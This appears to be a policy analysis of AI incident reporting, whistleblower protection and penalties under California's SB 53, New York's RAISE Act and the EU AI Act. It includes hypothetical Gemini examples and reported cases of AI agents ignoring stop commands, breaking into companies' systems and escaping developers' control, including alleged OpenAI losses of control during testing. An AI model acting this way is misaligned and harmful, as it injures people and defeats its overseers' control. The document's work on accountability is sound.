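SB 53 protects "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) forbids a developer from retaliating against them or silencing them by contract if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken SB 53's rules for developers.

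The second ground covers a failure to report an incident, so the employee does not have to show that anyone is still in danger. An employee who reasonably but wrongly believes an event was reportable is also protected.

The protection applies to disclosures to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate or fix the problem. It does not apply to disclosures to journalists or to Cal OES, which should have received Google's report. However, SB 53 leaves California's general whistleblower law in place, and that law also protects employees outside the covered group who report violations of SB 53.

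A large developer must also run an anonymous internal channel, give the employee who made a report monthly updates on its investigation, and show the disclosures to its officers and directors at least once a quarter. If the company punishes a covered employee for a disclosure, the employee can sue. Once the employee shows that the disclosure probably contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have done the same without the disclosure.

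The main weakness of California's whistleblower protections is that few people qualify for them. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed eligibility.

**Example – Three people who know about an injury**

Suppose a customer emails Google to say that a Gemini agent ignored a stop command and injured a worker. A support employee forwards the email to a safety engineer, who asks an outside contractor to help read the agent's logs. Google's managers then decide not to report the incident to California.

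The engineer is a covered employee and can report to the Attorney General. The support employee probably is not and would have to rely on the general law. SB 53 does not protect the contractor.

Recommendations that Governor Newsom released in November would extend the protection to contractors and former employees, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Covering contractors matters because an outside firm may hold the best evidence, as Irregular did in the May 2026 case.

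### Evaluators, victims and the press

Anyone can use the Cal OES portal, but SB 53 requires every report to include the same information. This includes whether the incident was associated with the company's internal use of a model, which an outsider will rarely know. The portal is most useful for incidents with witnesses, such as an agent injuring someone in a factory, and much less useful for a model's deception inside Google, which no outsider would see.

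If an AI agent breaks into a company's systems, the company may notice the intrusion without learning whose model was responsible. If the agent used a valid password, the logs may show an ordinary login. The company can announce a breach, as Hugging Face did in July, but may still need the developer to identify the model.

Outside evaluators often know much more, but none of the three regimes requires them to report. They also depend on developers for work. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, CalMatters reported. The November recommendations suggest that state officials could license auditors and assign them to companies. Newsom signed two laws in 2026 on registering evaluators and setting standards for them, but CalMatters notes that companies do not have to use those evaluators.

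SB 53 requires a large developer releasing a new frontier model to summarise how far third parties took part in its assessment of catastrophic risk. From that summary, a reporter can at least find out whether anyone outside the company examined the model closely.

Journalists and independent researchers have uncovered several incidents. CNA's *California sues OpenAI over AI models’ cyberattacks on Hugging Face, other companies* notes that AI companies often disclosed agent breakouts weeks or months late, in some cases only after researchers had found them. In the Gemini case, Google confirmed the intrusions after a newspaper reported them.

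These discoveries are probably a small part of the total. California alleges that OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state says this is more than OpenAI has disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers have found, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

The figure shows how little outsiders may see of what happens in a developer's tests. It does not show that OpenAI broke its reporting duty, because California does not require developers to report a loss of control that injures no one. Nobody outside Google has a comparable figure for Gemini.

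### What authorities can find out by asking

SB 53 does not give Cal OES the power to inspect a company or demand its logs, and it does not require developers to keep those logs. The Attorney General can issue subpoenas, and served one on OpenAI in late September 2026. According to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), his office was also monitoring the wider AI industry's compliance with state law.

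A subpoena may not produce much information. In a later complaint, California accused OpenAI of answering its subpoena with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office, and no court has ruled on the allegations.

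More directly, the AI Office can use Article 91 of the AI Act to require a provider of general-purpose models to produce the documents and information needed to show compliance, including with the duty to report serious incidents. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that each request must set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model.

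It first used this power in August 2026. One set of requests asked about the safety and security of models, external evaluations, and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, but that was a Saturday, so the date of 24 August given in Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* is more likely.

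The Commission has not named the companies that received its requests. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed that the first set went to developers of some of the most advanced models. Google fits that description, so it probably received one, but neither Google nor the Commission has confirmed this.

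Even so, the request might not have revealed the Gemini intrusions, which Google had known about for weeks by late August. Explaining how Google monitors its models does not necessarily require listing what the monitoring has found. Google would have found it hard to leave out the Gemini intrusions if asked about every unauthorised intrusion since May.

### What the public will see

SB 53 exempts incident reports, summaries of internal risk, and covered employees' disclosures from California's Public Records Act. Cal OES and the Attorney General may pass incident reports to the Legislature, the Governor, federal bodies or other state agencies, but must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. CalMatters reports that even legislators may receive redacted versions.

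Cal OES must produce its anonymised annual account from January 2027, and the Attorney General must produce a similar one on reports from covered employees. Few companies train models above the compute threshold, so officials may have to keep both accounts vague to avoid identifying a company.

**Example – What a count could reveal**

Suppose newspapers report that a Gemini agent escaped its operator's control and killed someone. If the next Cal OES account shows no deaths from a loss of control, readers can infer that Google probably did not report the death.

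If newspapers have covered fatal incidents at five companies and the account shows only four, readers can tell that a report is missing but not which company's it is. If Google's incident never reached the newspapers, readers can't tell from the account that anything is missing.

New York's reports will be confidential too. Its public list of registered developers will show who must report, but not whether they have. In Europe, Article 55(3) of the AI Act applies the Act's confidentiality rules to information from incident reports. The Act has no equivalent of the two states' annual accounts.

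None of the three jurisdictions appears to have published the number of reports it has received. The Cal OES reporting page doesn't give a figure. The public learns about reports mostly from officials' answers to questions, such as the Commission spokesperson's confirmation that OpenAI had not formally reported the RubyGems incident. A journalist could ask the same question about a Gemini incident and might get an answer, but would first need to know about the incident.

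### Penalties for not reporting

The European maximum comes from Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), and New York's figures come from Governor Hochul's December 2025 announcement of the agreed RAISE Act.

| | California | New York, from 2027 | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
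| Who can seek or impose it | Attorney General, through the courts | Attorney General, through the courts | European Commission |
| Ceiling for Google's first missed report | $1 million | $1 million | About $12 billion |

Alphabet reported revenue of about $403 billion for 2025, so the European ceiling of 3% is $12.1 billion, about 12,000 times California's. The ceiling would be almost the same if the fine were based on Google's own turnover, because Google earns nearly all of Alphabet's revenue.

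The AI Office can set a fine large enough to matter to Google, though no regulator would impose $12 billion for one late report. California's maximum penalty of $1 million is too small to matter, since Alphabet takes in that much about every 80 seconds. The California penalty must also depend on the severity of the violation, so Google would pay less than the maximum for a short delay.

If Google failed to report an incident, made a misleading statement about it and broke its own framework, the Attorney General could seek up to $3 million for the three violations. SB 53 doesn't specify whether each day of delay counts as a new violation. According to National Law Review, SB 53 doesn't let people harmed by an incident sue Google for failing to report it, although they may have claims under other laws.

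Bad publicity and claims under other laws would probably cost Google more than the American penalties. That gives it a reason to report events that outsiders are likely to discover. The incentive is weakest when a model deceives its developer, because outsiders are least likely to notice such an event and it is often reportable only in the American states, where the penalties are low.

### False statements about the framework

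SB 53 separately bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about how they implement or comply with their own frameworks. Neither ban applies to a statement made in good faith that was reasonable in the circumstances.

A company that hides an incident could violate the bans when it later has to describe its safety record. Before releasing a new frontier model, Google must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments. If an unreported incident had changed one of those assessments and Google left the result out of the summary, the Attorney General could argue that the summary was misleading.

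A claim about the framework would be much harder to prove. The Attorney General would first have to show what the framework required, and Google promises only to "strive" to learn from incidents. If its staff held one meeting after an incident and decided to change nothing, Google could say it had followed the framework, and nothing in the text would clearly contradict that.

Google's firmer promises are easier to check. For example, it promises periodic risk assessments for models at the stealth TCL. If Google said it had kept that promise but had no documents of any assessment, that would be good evidence that the statement was false.

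Google almost certainly did not break either ban by claiming that its safety checks had worked during the May intrusions. The claim has little to do with catastrophic risk, and Google could point out that the model did stop.

A company might prefer vague language because a court can compare a specific assurance with what happened. In California's case against OpenAI, for example, the Attorney General's office alleges that OpenAI assured the public that its tests ran under strict controls and constant oversight.

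### Enforcement so far

No authority appears to have penalised a developer for failing to report an incident under any of the three regimes.

The strongest action yet is the lawsuit that Attorney General Rob Bonta filed against OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents in which OpenAI's agents acted without authorisation. Bonta's office accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and breaking a law against unfair or fraudulent business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). News accounts of the case do not mention a claim that OpenAI failed to report to Cal OES. Such a claim would be awkward for the state, because a Cal OES official had told legislators that the attack did not meet the reporting threshold.

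Bonta is seeking $2,500 per violation and an order requiring OpenAI to introduce monitoring and secure test environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). If the court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the penalty would be only $200,000, so the order could affect OpenAI far more.

The case matters to Google, which isn't a defendant, because SB 53 leaves duties under other laws intact. Google could face a similar lawsuit over an intrusion by Gemini, even one it did not have to report. OpenAI's spokesperson complained that the state had singled out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

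The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and "other artificial intelligence companies" over possible risks to consumers, according to Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026), which does not name Google. In mid-October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic legal demands for documents, including some on safety incidents, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

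The FTC may issue further demands, but reports differ about who would receive them. CBS News refers to "third-party organizations", which could include evaluators such as Irregular. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* refers to third-party AI companies, which could include Google. The inquiry could uncover an incident that Google had not reported. But it concerns consumer protection, so even a demand to Google would not mean that the FTC suspected the company of breaking a reporting rule.

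### Should the reports be public?

The California Legislature kept the reports confidential because publication could "threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident". This reason is convincing in the first days after an incident. If a published report explained how a Gemini agent got past a hospital's defences, attackers could use the same method on other hospitals that had not yet fixed the weakness.

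Confidentiality may also make companies more candid, since a company that expected its report to become public would probably write as little as possible. But the exemption covers only public records requests. SB 53 does not bar courts from ordering a company to produce its report in a lawsuit, so a cautious lawyer may keep the report short anyway.

If incident reports were published, outsiders could check whether companies file them. Customers, injured people and former staff could compare the reports with what they know and notice if one was missing. In SB 53, the Legislature found more generally that greater transparency can advance accountability, competition and public trust. Publication would also help other developers, who cannot learn from an anonymous count which safeguard failed.

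Both sides have a point, but the security argument for confidentiality is weaker once companies have fixed the flaw, and SB 53 sets no date after which a report becomes public. Cal OES could publish the developer's name and a short description of the incident after a fixed delay, and withhold technical details for longer. The Legislature would probably have to change the law first, because SB 53 requires the annual account to be anonymous.

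Companies can publish more on their own. CNA reported that OpenAI adopted a disclosure policy on 16 September under which it would lean towards transparency "even when significance is uncertain".
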